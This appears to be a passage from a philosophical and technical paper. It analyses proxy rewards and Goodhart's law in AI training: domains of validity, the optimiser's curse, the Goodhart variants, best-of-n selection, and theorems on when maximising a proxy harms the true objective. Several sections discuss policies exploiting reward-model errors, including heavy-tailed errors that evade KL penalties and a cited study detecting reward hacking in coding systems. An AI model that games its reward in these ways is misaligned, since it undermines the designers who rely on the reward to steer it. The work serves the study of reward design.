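One response is to require only an ordering, which ranks outcomes from better to worse without measuring the differences between them. This is enough for many purposes. Neth shows that one of the conditions under which optimising a proxy leaves things worse than they started requires only an ordering, even an incomplete one in which some outcomes can't be compared. Reward designers also begin with comparisons, asking people which of two answers is better.

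The analogy is weaker if the true objective is only an ordering, because the proxy error then has no definite size. The designer can still set a tolerance for the share of pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, say one in ten. But this counts all wrong rankings equally, so swapping two poems of nearly equal quality is as bad as ranking dangerous medical advice above safe advice.

Sometimes a group's preferences don't even form an ordering. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and a third prefers C to A and A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model of the usual kind gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent this cycle and will impose an order that the group doesn't have. In such a case the "true objective" is itself an idealisation by the designer. Roussos thinks the Bayesian assumption that a person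 can compare her confidence in any two propositions is false in much the same way. This needn't make a proxy useless, since scientists also check models against better models that have idealisations of their own, but the designer can no longer describe the proxy error as a distance from the truth.

A subset proxy or a simpler formula could still be an idealisation despite these objections, but the objections suggest that it is among the idealisations whose limits scientists find hard to establish.

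### What is the designer assuming?

The assumption that what the reward omits does not matter could be any of Musgrave's three kinds. Nobody believes it as a negligibility assumption, which in the department's case would mean that originality hardly affects research success, whatever the researchers do.

The department might reasonably believe the more modest claim that a longer list of papers usually means more successful research, as long as its researchers write the kinds of papers they have always written. Under that condition, significance may not vary much from one researcher to another. This is a domain assumption, on which leaving out significance makes little difference among people who work in the usual way, even if significance is important. Similarly, a chatbot designer who has compared her reward model with human judgement on the reference policy's answers has evidence about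 answers like those. She can defend the claim that the omissions do not matter for the policies she has already seen, but usually not a stronger claim.

She might also mean it heuristically, as a plan to start with a simple reward and add what is missing later. That is a sensible way to work, provided that she adds it before she releases the system.

Tractability, Hindriks's addition to the scheme, explains why the designer leaves something out but gives her no reason to think the omission is harmless. A later paper, *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks, 2006), separates these questions more sharply by distinguishing first-order assumptions, which state that some factor is absent or has no effect, from second-order assumptions, which state why or for what purpose somebody makes the first-order ones. A reward function contains at most the first-order assumptions,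 so designers would have to write the second-order ones down somewhere else. For example, a program that counts papers is identical whether its author thinks originality is negligible, constant among her colleagues or something to deal with next year. The unnoticed retreats that worried Musgrave would be even easier here, because there may be no written assumption at all.

An economist who assumes a balanced budget can also check whether a country has one, and her theory normally doesn't affect whether the country continues to meet that condition. But when a designer assumes that the policy behaves like those she has checked, she is about to put it through training that is meant to change it.

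### Measuring and maximising

Domain assumptions raise the question of what the model is for. Parker (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by its overall accuracy. On her account, a model is adequate for a purpose if users of a given kind, following a given method in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose with it. Her example is a computer model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. It might be adequate for government forecasters who want to know, up to 48 hours ahead, whether the water will pass a dangerous level at certain places. It might still be inadequate for someone who estimates the starting conditions by a different method, because an idealisation in the model could amplify that method's errors.

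Different purposes often need different models of the same thing. In an example Roussos borrows from the philosopher Paul Teller, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves, and as a collection of moving particles when they study how a drop of ink spreads. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded some of the models in a recent international comparison, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

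Parker concludes that a model's past successes may provide little evidence that it will work for a new purpose. This applies to proxies because measuring with a proxy and maximising it are different purposes.

Suppose a reference policy has written 1,000 answers whose true values range from 0 to just under 9 on a ten-point scale. The reward model scores 990 of them correctly but gives the other ten 9.5, though each is worth only 4. A designer who uses these scores to estimate the answers' average quality will overestimate it by a negligible 0.055 points. The reward model will also agree with human judgement on at least 98% of random pairs, so by ordinary standards it measures quality very well.

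Now suppose she uses the reward model to choose the best of the 1,000 answers. She is certain to get one of the ten bad ones and miss an answer worth nearly 9. Only her purpose has changed, and the 990 perfectly accurate scores don't help with the new one.

There are intermediate cases. If she draws two answers at random and keeps the one with the higher score, the chance that the pair includes an overrated answer is about 2%. If she keeps the highest-scoring of 100 new answers, and the reward model keeps overrating answers at the same rate, the chance that the 100 include an overrated one is about 63%. "Maximising" therefore covers many purposes of increasing difficulty, and a proxy can be adequate for only the easy ones.

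An inaccurate proxy can also be a perfect target for optimisation. A reward model that scores every answer exactly three points too high still gives the best answer the highest score. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" when, somewhere near the starting state, increasing the proxy also increases true utility. This condition concerns the direction of change, whereas the physicist's domain of validity concerns the size of the error. A designer who wants to improve a policy needs the proxy to get the direction right, and small errors on the answers she has checked don't guarantee that.

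Parker also points out that a model can be adequate because all its errors are small, or because it has large errors that mostly cancel out. This distinction is especially important when a policy is trained to maximise the model's output. Suppose a reward model scores long answers too high and technical answers too low. If the reference policy's long answers are mostly technical, the two errors cancel and the scores look accurate. But a policy trained on those scores can learn to write long answers that aren't technical, which the reward model will score too high. Measuring only the total error on the reference policy's answers would not reveal this problem.

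Scientists sometimes use a simplified model to choose between actions, and Parker discusses one such case at length. In 2014, Haasnoot and colleagues built a fast, simplified model of the Rhine delta to screen and rank water policies for the Netherlands through the rest of the century. They couldn't test it directly, because at most one of the future climates it covers will happen, so they checked whether it put past water levels in certain lakes on the right side of the threshold for serious damage, and compared it with more complex models. They also changed features of the dikes in the model and asked whether experts found the resulting reductions in flood damage plausible. This last test is the closest to what a reward designer needs, because it concerns the effects of acting. Parker notes that they never explain why passing the whole set of tests is enough. Designers who declare a reward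 model ready for training usually don't explain this either.

One worry is that Parker blames good models for other people's misuse of them. She replies that a model can be inadequate for one type of use and adequate for another, and that the remedy may be to change the method rather than the model. By this standard, the designer could still be right to trust the reward model with ten bad scores to estimate averages, or to choose between two answers at a time.

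Human ratings are subject to the same test. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that scientists should judge data, too, by their fitness for particular purposes. Ratings that show which of two ordinary answers people prefer may be unfit for training a policy that will write very unusual ones. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the test can stop being a good one when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them, and gives an example from microbiome research. This could also happen with ratings, since a team that collects them to compare chatbots can't check that they are adequate for a training run that a different company will design two years later.

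For a physicist, the limits of an idealisation became knowable through a fuller theory, an independent measurement and a tolerance. Designers usually have less to go on, and what they have depends on the sort of proxy:

| Sort of proxy | Fuller theory | Independent measurement | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the features (papers for research success) | Rarely, because nobody knows how to trade the omitted features against the counted ones | Sometimes, for example if experts read a sample of the papers | Hard to state as a number until somebody puts a value on what was omitted |
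| Simpler formula (equal weights for accuracy and clarity) | In part, if designers know the form of the true formula but not the weights | Often for the features, and roughly for the weights if people's choices are consistent | Can be stated in points, and gives a boundary once designers can bound the weights |
| Correlated quantity (smiles for happiness) | Only if somebody can explain why the two go together and what would separate them | In part, for example by asking people how they feel | Easy to state for measuring, but gives no boundary for maximising without that explanation |

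## How can optimisation push a system out of the domain of validity?

So far, someone else has chosen the physicist's ramps. If a program searches for the ramp with the best predicted result, it also chooses the conditions in which people will rely on the prediction. This can make the same false assumption much more dangerous or much safer.

### An optimiser chooses the ramp

A warehouse manager wants to slide crates of china down from a platform 1 metre high, with each crate accelerating as gently as possible while still reaching the bottom. The friction coefficient μ is 0.1, as before, but the program that designs the ramp uses the frictionless model. In that model, a crate on a ramp of height h and length L accelerates at gh/L and always reaches the bottom. Longer ramps are then always gentler, so the program picks the longest one that fits in the warehouse.

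| Longest ramp allowed | Predicted acceleration | Actual acceleration | Arrival speed as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.9 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² | 91% |
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 71% |
| 10 m | 0.98 m/s² | 0.005 m/s² | 7% |
| 20 m | 0.49 m/s² | none | the crate never moves |

The frictionless speed is accurate to within 10% on ramps up to about 2.1 metres long, according to the error formula for the crate. A small warehouse therefore happens to keep the program inside the domain of validity. At 5 metres the program is well outside it, and beyond about 10 metres the crate stays at the top while the model still predicts a safe arrival. The range of options grows across the rows of the table, while the model and the program stay the same.

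The 5-metre ramp is still the right choice, though. A program that took friction into account would also pick it, because a longer ramp is gentler as long as the crate moves. The china has an even smoother ride than the model predicts, so the large error in the arrival speed does no harm. If the warehouse allows 20 metres, however, the best ramp is just under 10 metres long, and the program picks a 20-metre one, on which the crate won't slide at all. So an optimiser can keep making good choices for a while after it leaves the domain of validity, and then fail completely.

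Now suppose the warehouse is moving sandbags and wants the fastest descent. The frictionless model gives the time to the bottom as √(2h/g)/sin θ, which is shortest on the steepest ramp. A load barely presses on a steep ramp, so there is little friction. If the steepest ramp allowed is 60°, the sandbags arrive at 97% of the predicted speed, and at 80° they arrive at 99%. A vertical drop has no error from friction. Widening the range of allowed ramps therefore makes the model *more* accurate for the ramp the program chooses.

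Optimisation can push a system out of the domain of validity or further into it, depending on whether the model's error is large or small for the options that score best. Optimising for gentleness favours shallow ramps, where the error is large, while optimising for speed favours steep ramps, where it is small. A designer who knows only that her model is accurate on typical ramps can't tell which will happen.

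### Why a high score can mean a large error

A proxy's score for any option x is the sum of two parts,

P(x) = V(x) + E(x),

where V is the true objective and E is the proxy error. An option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and an optimiser that receives only the total can't tell these apart.

Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is really best. Since a scores at least as high as b,

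V(a) + E(a) ≥ V(b) + E(b),

and therefore

E(a) − E(b) ≥ V(b) − V(a) ≥ 0.

The chosen option's error is at least as large as the best option's, and the value lost by choosing it is at most the difference between the two errors. If every option in the search has an error between −ε and ε, the loss is at most 2ε. A domain of validity can therefore limit the loss, but only if it covers every option in the search. If it covers 99.9% of them, a single badly overrated option from the remainder can still be chosen.

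None of this implies that the true objective must eventually decline as the proxy rises, and for some pairs of proxy and objective it doesn't. *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that people often confuse the claim that it must decline with the tautology that maximising a proxy does no better than maximising the true objective itself.

*All I know is Goodhart* gives an example of a harmful proxy error and a harmless one of the same size. A factory's owner wants nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. If a powerful optimiser produces a million pieces, of which ten are nails, the proxy error is +999,990. An eccentric owner might instead want twice the number of pieces *minus* the number of nails. The same output is worth 1,999,990 to her, so the error is −999,990, yet maximising the count has served her very well. According to the essay, goals like hers hardly make sense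 as candidates for what anyone wants. This seems right, but it is a fact about people's goals and can't be worked out from the size of the error.

### Selecting for noise

Optimisation favours overrated options even if the proxy is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In their illustration, which the encyclopaedia entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, even though the option is worth nothing. With 100 worthless options the highest estimate would average about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

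The effect is worse if some estimates are less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five options worth $10 each, with estimation errors of about $2, and five that would each lose $20, with errors of about $100. Nine times out of ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options. A search that ignores how reliable the estimates are therefore tends to pick the options it has the least information about, which most people would avoid. A training algorithm that doesn't list its options, but repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score, will also move towards overestimates.

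In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant expanded on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant that distinguished four ways a proxy can fail when people optimise it. In one of these, the *regressional* effect, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

The simplest case to calculate is one where V and E are independent, normally distributed, and have the same variance. Let each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the two parts behave identically, they contribute equally, on average, to any given total. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. More generally, for normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true value is

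E[V | P = p] = p × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where σ_V² and σ_E² are the variances of the true value and the error. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value, 80% of a high score is real.

The designer should still pick the option with the highest score here, because an option that scores 5 is worth 2.5 on average and one that scores 4 is worth 2. But she should expect the option's value to be half its score.

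But the proxy becomes less informative among the top options. Across all options in the equal-variance case, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. Among the top 1% by score it is about 0.30, because their scores are close together and luck accounts for much of the variation in their true values. Their average true value is still 1.9, far above the overall average of zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with independent normal errors this correlation tends to zero as the selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the result to normal errors that are correlated with the goal. They found that the goal keeps rising as the correlation fades, provided the goal varies more than the error, and they call this case "benign".

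*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this effect doesn't deserve the name of Goodhart's law. If taller people are on average better at basketball, somebody who picks players by height alone will miss the best one, but height was already an imperfect measure and hasn't become a worse one. The objection is a good one. The effect fits awkwardly with Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, because in the normally distributed case an extra point of score corresponds to half a point of true value at the top of the range, just as it does in the middle.

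For the same reason, the regressional effect does not take an optimiser out of the domain of validity. The chosen option may well have an error larger than the designer's tolerance, but this is due to chance and doesn't show that the proxy is worse in those conditions. No boundary like the crate's 28° would have excluded it, because the errors are equally large on average for every kind of option.

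The effect can also be severe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. A very high score then most likely comes from one enormous error, and is almost no evidence of the true value. If the true value has much lighter tails and is independent of the error, the average true value among the top-scoring options falls back towards the average for all options as selection gets stricter. The designer loses the whole benefit of selection, even though the relationship between the proxy and the goal hasn't changed.

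### Reaching conditions where the relation has changed

The china illustrates a different effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal*. Selection pushes the system into a region where the previously observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The choice of a 20-metre ramp was not bad luck, and building a second one would not help.

They distinguish two forms of it. In *model insufficiency*, the relation is the same everywhere, but the designer has learned or chosen too simple a model of it. For example, she may fit a straight line to a curve because the curve's higher-order terms are small in the range she has observed. Optimisation then moves the system towards the range where those terms matter.

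Suppose that the true value of a chatbot's answer depends on its length x, in hundreds of words, as

V = x − x²/20.

The designer has seen only answers of up to 200 words. At that length the true value V is 1.8 and the linear proxy P = x gives 2, which is close enough for her. But an optimiser that maximises P will make answers as long as it can. At 1,000 words the proxy score is 10 and the true value is 5, its maximum. At 2,000 words the proxy score is 20 and the true value is 0.

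If her tolerance is 0.2 points, the domain of validity ends at 200 words, but the true value keeps rising until 1,000. Between 200 and 1,000 words, the optimiser is outside the domain and still improving the answers, like the program that chose the 5-metre ramp. Leaving the domain removes the designer's reason to trust the proxy, but it doesn't guarantee worse results. Showing when results do get worse requires separate arguments.

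The other form is a *change in regime*, in which the relation itself differs in another region, so even a perfect fit to the observed data would mislead. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Above that speed, a given reading goes with more damage than the earlier readings would suggest. In another, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

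The china example shows both forms. On ramps up to about 10 metres long, the problem is model insufficiency, because the frictionless model omits a term that grows with the length of the ramp. On longer ramps, the crate doesn't move, so no equation for a sliding crate applies. Someone who had measured crates on ramps of 1 to 5 metres could correct the speed formula accurately and still wrongly expect a crate to slide on the longer ramps.

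Measuring the chosen option again can help a designer tell noise from an extremal effect. In the equal-variance example, if she scores it a second time with a fresh, independent error, its score will drop from 4 to about 2. The frictionless formula gives the same answer for the 20-metre ramp every time she calculates it, because its error comes from the ramp's slope. A reward model also repeats its errors when it scores the same answer twice. A second reward model would reveal only the errors the two models don't share, and if both learned from similar data, they may well be wrong about the same strange answers.

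### When acting on a proxy changes what it means

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variants involve more than selection among existing options. In the *causal* effect, somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A company that picks windy sites for its windmills may build so many in one area that they slow the wind. A café owner who chooses friendly staff by their smiles may choose well, but if she orders all her staff to smile, their smiles will no longer show which of them are friendly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a similar worry that systems that recommend videos or posts can change what people want to see. A test on a fixed set of past data would not detect this change.

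Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal effect doesn't require any mistake about the relationships involved. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, instead attributes every such failure to ignorance or limits on computation. He has a separate category for cases where a person's understanding of the causes was right until her own intervention made it wrong. Mateusz seems to be right, because a windmill company that fully understood how windmills affect the wind would have allowed for that effect.

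In the *adversarial* effect, another agent with different goals causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people then bred cobras to kill them. Such agents cause failures through the other effects. Cobra breeders change the causes of the measure, while somebody else might steer a regulator towards extreme cases.

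Writers don't use these terms consistently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to AI systems that write software, defines "regressional" as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. In its example, a system is told to make a program fast. Speed is correlated with good engineering under normal effort, but under hard optimisation the system writes fast code that is impossible to maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions would make this an extremal effect, because the relation between speed and quality has changed. The difference matters because a designer who attributed it to noise would discount the scores and still pick the fastest program.

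### Using a model and searching with it

Newtonian mechanics was reliable for the engineers of 1850 because nothing about their work favoured speeds near that of light. Someone who uses a model passively in this way encounters its failures about as often as they occur in ordinary conditions. A forecast that is badly wrong on one day in a thousand will mislead a daily user about once every three years.

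A search changes how often the failures occur. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. The score is 60% acceptability, which the designer wants, and 40% a spurious quality that she doesn't care about.

| Answer | How often the reference policy writes it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
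| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Like the reward model with ten overrated answers, this proxy is a good measure of acceptability but a bad target for optimisation. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88 over the reference policy's answers, but an optimiser that can choose any answer will pick the bad one every time.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many answers, n, the designer draws before keeping the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, the average acceptability is 0.74. It rises to 0.84 with n = 4, because she usually gets the good answer instead of the mediocre one. It falls to 0.81 with n = 10 and to 0.47 with n = 100, when the bad answer appears in 87% of batches and always scores highest. A designer who tried only n = 2 and n = 4 would see steady improvement and might conclude that more optimisation was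 better.

Keeping the best of n answers can make any kind of answer at most n times as common, because a rare kind can only win if it appears in the batch. The 2% of answers that are bad can become at most 4% of the winners with n = 2, and at most 20% with n = 10 (the actual figure is 18%). Passive use and search can therefore be compared by how much selection they apply. A very rare failure can become frequent only under a lot of selection.

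It also shows why an ordinary check provides little reassurance about a strong optimiser. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times. If the designer checks 400 randomly chosen answers, she has about a 4% chance of seeing one of that kind. If she then generates 50,000 new answers to keep the highest-scoring one, the chance that the batch contains at least one answer of that kind is over 99%, and she will keep it if the reward model overrates it enough. Training is not limited by n, because it changes how often the policy writes each kind of answer.

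## Under what conditions does optimising a proxy make things worse?

An optimiser can leave the proxy's domain of validity and still improve the true objective, so the claim that it must eventually do harm needs a further assumption. The best-known one is that the things people want compete for limited resources.

### What happens to the features a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds a model on this assumption. A state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. Raising any feature raises the state's cost, and only states within a fixed cost limit are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound, or floor. The designer gives the system a subset proxy, which rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest. The system then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

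If the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. Suppose instead that the system has settled on the highest possible proxy score while some omitted feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would reduce the cost without changing the proxy score, because the proxy ignores the feature. Provided the cost changes continuously, without jumps, the system could then raise one of the features in the proxy slightly and stay within the cost limit. The new state would have a higher proxy score than the supposed maximum, which is a contradiction.

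The proof doesn't depend on how much people value the omitted features or which algorithm does the optimising. Neth adds that it doesn't use the true objective, so it also covers proxies that correlate with that objective. If a manager wants happy staff but maximises smiles, and the two compete for the same budget, happiness falls to its minimum, however closely it correlated with smiles before.

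This doesn't yet prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted features matter little enough, giving them up may be right.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible site has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and no feature can go below zero. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. If the system shifts resources evenly to those two, the total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, with nothing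 left for diversity or well-being. They found that the site eventually loses value whichever two features the designers choose.

### A world of happiness and beauty

Neth has a simpler example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true objective is x + y, both floors are zero, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the limit as the unit before. The best state has equal amounts of both features, so 2^x = 10, x and y are each about 3.32, and the total is 6.64.

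Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest at y = 0, where 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25, well below the best possible total. Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. The table shows an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and leaves beauty unchanged until it reaches the cost limit.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total |
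|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but the last unit of beauty buys only 0.08 units of happiness. Overall the world loses 1.75.

If the world instead starts at (2, 2), the total starts at 4, rises to 6 when the optimiser reaches the limit at (4, 2), and then falls to the same 4.25. The world still ends up slightly better off, but it would have gained eight times as much if the optimiser had stopped at the limit. Neth calls the shortfall from the best possible state the *ideal proxy loss*, which is 2.39 here from either starting point. This is also how much it would be worth giving up to find and maximise the true objective instead.

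The turning point depends on each feature's *sensitivity*, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as the extra value from a little more of the feature, divided by the extra resources it uses. In Neth's example, happiness has the higher sensitivity when happiness (x) is below beauty (y), so trading beauty for happiness raises the total value. A world that starts on the limit at (2, 4) therefore improves until both features reach 3.32, and gets worse after that.

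Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the designer puts the most sensitive features in the proxy, with the right trade-offs between them, then near the starting state any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true objective. They have to assume that the system doesn't waste resources, because otherwise it could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy.

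### When a loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, to find out when optimisation must end badly. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the states within the cost limit that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, even without the floors. Roughly, a world that changes far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or falls below that level of utility.

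The happiness example satisfies this condition. If beauty had no floor, it could fall without limit, but happiness could never rise above 4.32, so the total would also fall without limit. Suppose instead that the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The set of good states is unbounded, so Compactness fails, and maximising the proxy also maximises the true objective.

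Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any proxy of this kind can push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

Neth thinks Compactness is too weak because of this proviso. With a floor of zero for beauty, the world that starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25. With a floor of −1, the same world would lose, ending with a total of about 3.3. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the floors, so a designer can't use it to tell whether her system will do harm.

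He also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we replace the total x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising happiness still turns (3, 3) into something worse. But every state now has a utility above zero, so the set of states with utility of at least zero includes everything within the cost limit. Without the floors, that set is unbounded, so compactness fails even though the harm remains.

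Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* requires that every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so under this condition the resulting state can't be the best one. But it may still be better than the present state, as it is for the world that starts at (2, 2).

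*Actual Balance* rules this out. It requires that some omitted feature is currently above its floor, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. A world at (3, 3) satisfies it, because no state without beauty has a total above 4.25, but a world at (2, 2) does not. If Actual Balance holds, optimising the proxy will eventually make the world worse than it was at the start.

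Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports. The theorem establishes that the optimiser will push the omitted features to their floors, and Actual Balance is the claim that this would be worse than the present state. It is difficult to check whether the claim is true in a given case, because that requires some knowledge of the features the designer left out. Neth argues that it is often plausible, because the present state is usually at least somewhat well-rounded. It seems right for a working department whose papers have some significance, which would be worse off if they had none, however many it published. It is much less obvious for a language model whose answers are nearly useless before training, since almost any change might improve them.

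The theorem also gives only the state that the optimiser eventually reaches. Neth points out that working out how quickly the omitted features fall would require further assumptions about the path. Maximising a proxy for a week may therefore bring only benefits, even if Actual Balance holds.

### Improvements that cost nothing

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay about a different model of proxies, objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out improvements that make nothing else worse. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and is tired all day could improve her life in every respect by moving to her bed. The commenter thinks the model rules out such changes, along with deals that benefit both sides, such as a negotiation that avoids a war.

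This interpretation goes further than the model supports. Moving to the bed raises the cost, but the cost matters only at the limit. A world at (2, 2) can move directly to (3, 3), which is better in both respects.

The model assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the features in the proxy, which is false when one feature supports another. Suppose a school maximises exam marks and ignores how much its pupils sleep. Tired pupils do badly in exams, so the school can't raise marks by cutting their sleep to the minimum. The first step of the proof then fails, and pursuing higher marks protects sleep to some extent. The theorem therefore covers only omitted features that compete with the proxy, and a designer may not know which ones do.

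*Constructing Goodhart*, another online essay, gives a reason to expect competition in practice. It describes a factory that aims to make valuable nails and counts how many it makes. A mould chosen at random might well produce giant, useless nails, and a smaller one would improve both their number and their size. Real factories have usually made such changes already, because nobody objects to them. The remaining changes involve trade-offs, such as between the number of nails and their size, so increasing the count has to harm something else. This may still be worth doing for a while, for instance if a perfectionist factory makes far too few nails.

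In the essay's example, the number of nails is still a safe proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, but not for choosing the mould. The number of machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, while the mould also affects their size.

A reply in the discussion of *Constructing Goodhart* explains why people trust such proxies. While there is slack, raising x with everything else unchanged improves the total, so x looks like a good proxy everywhere except at the limit. A designer who checks her proxy while there is slack will get good results, but she can't use them to predict what happens once the slack is gone.

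### Errors unrelated to true value

In Neth's example the proxy error is x − (x + y), or −y, so it rises exactly as beauty falls. Error and true value are therefore closely connected. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and the later paper by Kwa and colleagues cover the case where the two are independent, as in the regressional effect. The result of optimising the proxy then depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

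If a designer accepts only options that score above a threshold t, a heavy-tailed error in the score can cancel the whole benefit of selection as t rises. The benefit vanishes if extreme true values become rare faster than extreme errors by more than a factor of t, and if the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. If the error instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution does, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as t rises, provided that the true value has no upper limit.

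A rough calculation shows how the difference depends on the tails of the distributions. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of its true value and an error, that both have standard normal distributions, with densities proportional to e^(−x²/2), and that the score is 6. Getting 3 from each is about 8,100 times as likely as getting 6 from one and 0 from the other, so high scores usually contain some true value. Now suppose that both have the much heavier-tailed density e^(−√|x|), and that the score is 100. Getting 100 from one and 0 from the other is about 63 times as likely as getting 50 from each. The score is then nearly all true value or nearly all error, and if the error has even slightly heavier tails than the true value, the score is nearly always error.

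Kwa and colleagues show that this also undermines a common safeguard. Designers often penalise a policy for moving away from the reference policy, and measure the movement by *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions by averaging over outputs of the first. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one in 10¹⁸ of the reference policy's outputs has an error above a million. A new policy produces such outputs once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003, compared with about 0.19 for keeping the better of two answers. The new policy's true performance is almost unchanged. Policies built this way can reach any average proxy score while their KL divergence stays this small. If the errors are light-tailed, no policy can do this.

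To find out which case applies to reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but found none extreme enough to exploit in this way. They acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the space and that future rewards may be different.

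If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimisation should keep improving the true value. In earlier experiments, however, heavy optimisation against small reward models lowered it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to have qualities that people dislike.

If a proxy's error is independent of the true value, options with high proxy scores are never worse on average than options chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and independent errors can produce only the weak form.

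Without independence, a proxy can be harmful even if it is unbiased. Suppose ordinary plans are worth between 0 and 5, and an evaluator always scores them correctly. Reckless plans are worth −10, but the evaluator scores half of them 10 and the other half −30. The errors average zero for both kinds of plan, but as long as there are a few reckless plans, one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and find that a heavy-tailed error can then produce the strong form if the goal has light tails.

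Light tails aren't enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, an option that scores 20 is worth 4 on average. Now remove the error completely from every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. This makes the proxy more accurate, but an option that scores 20 is now almost certainly a mediocre one with a huge error, worth less than 1. Raising the threshold no longer helps much. (They give the limit of the average true value as 0. It is actually 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold, but their point survives.)

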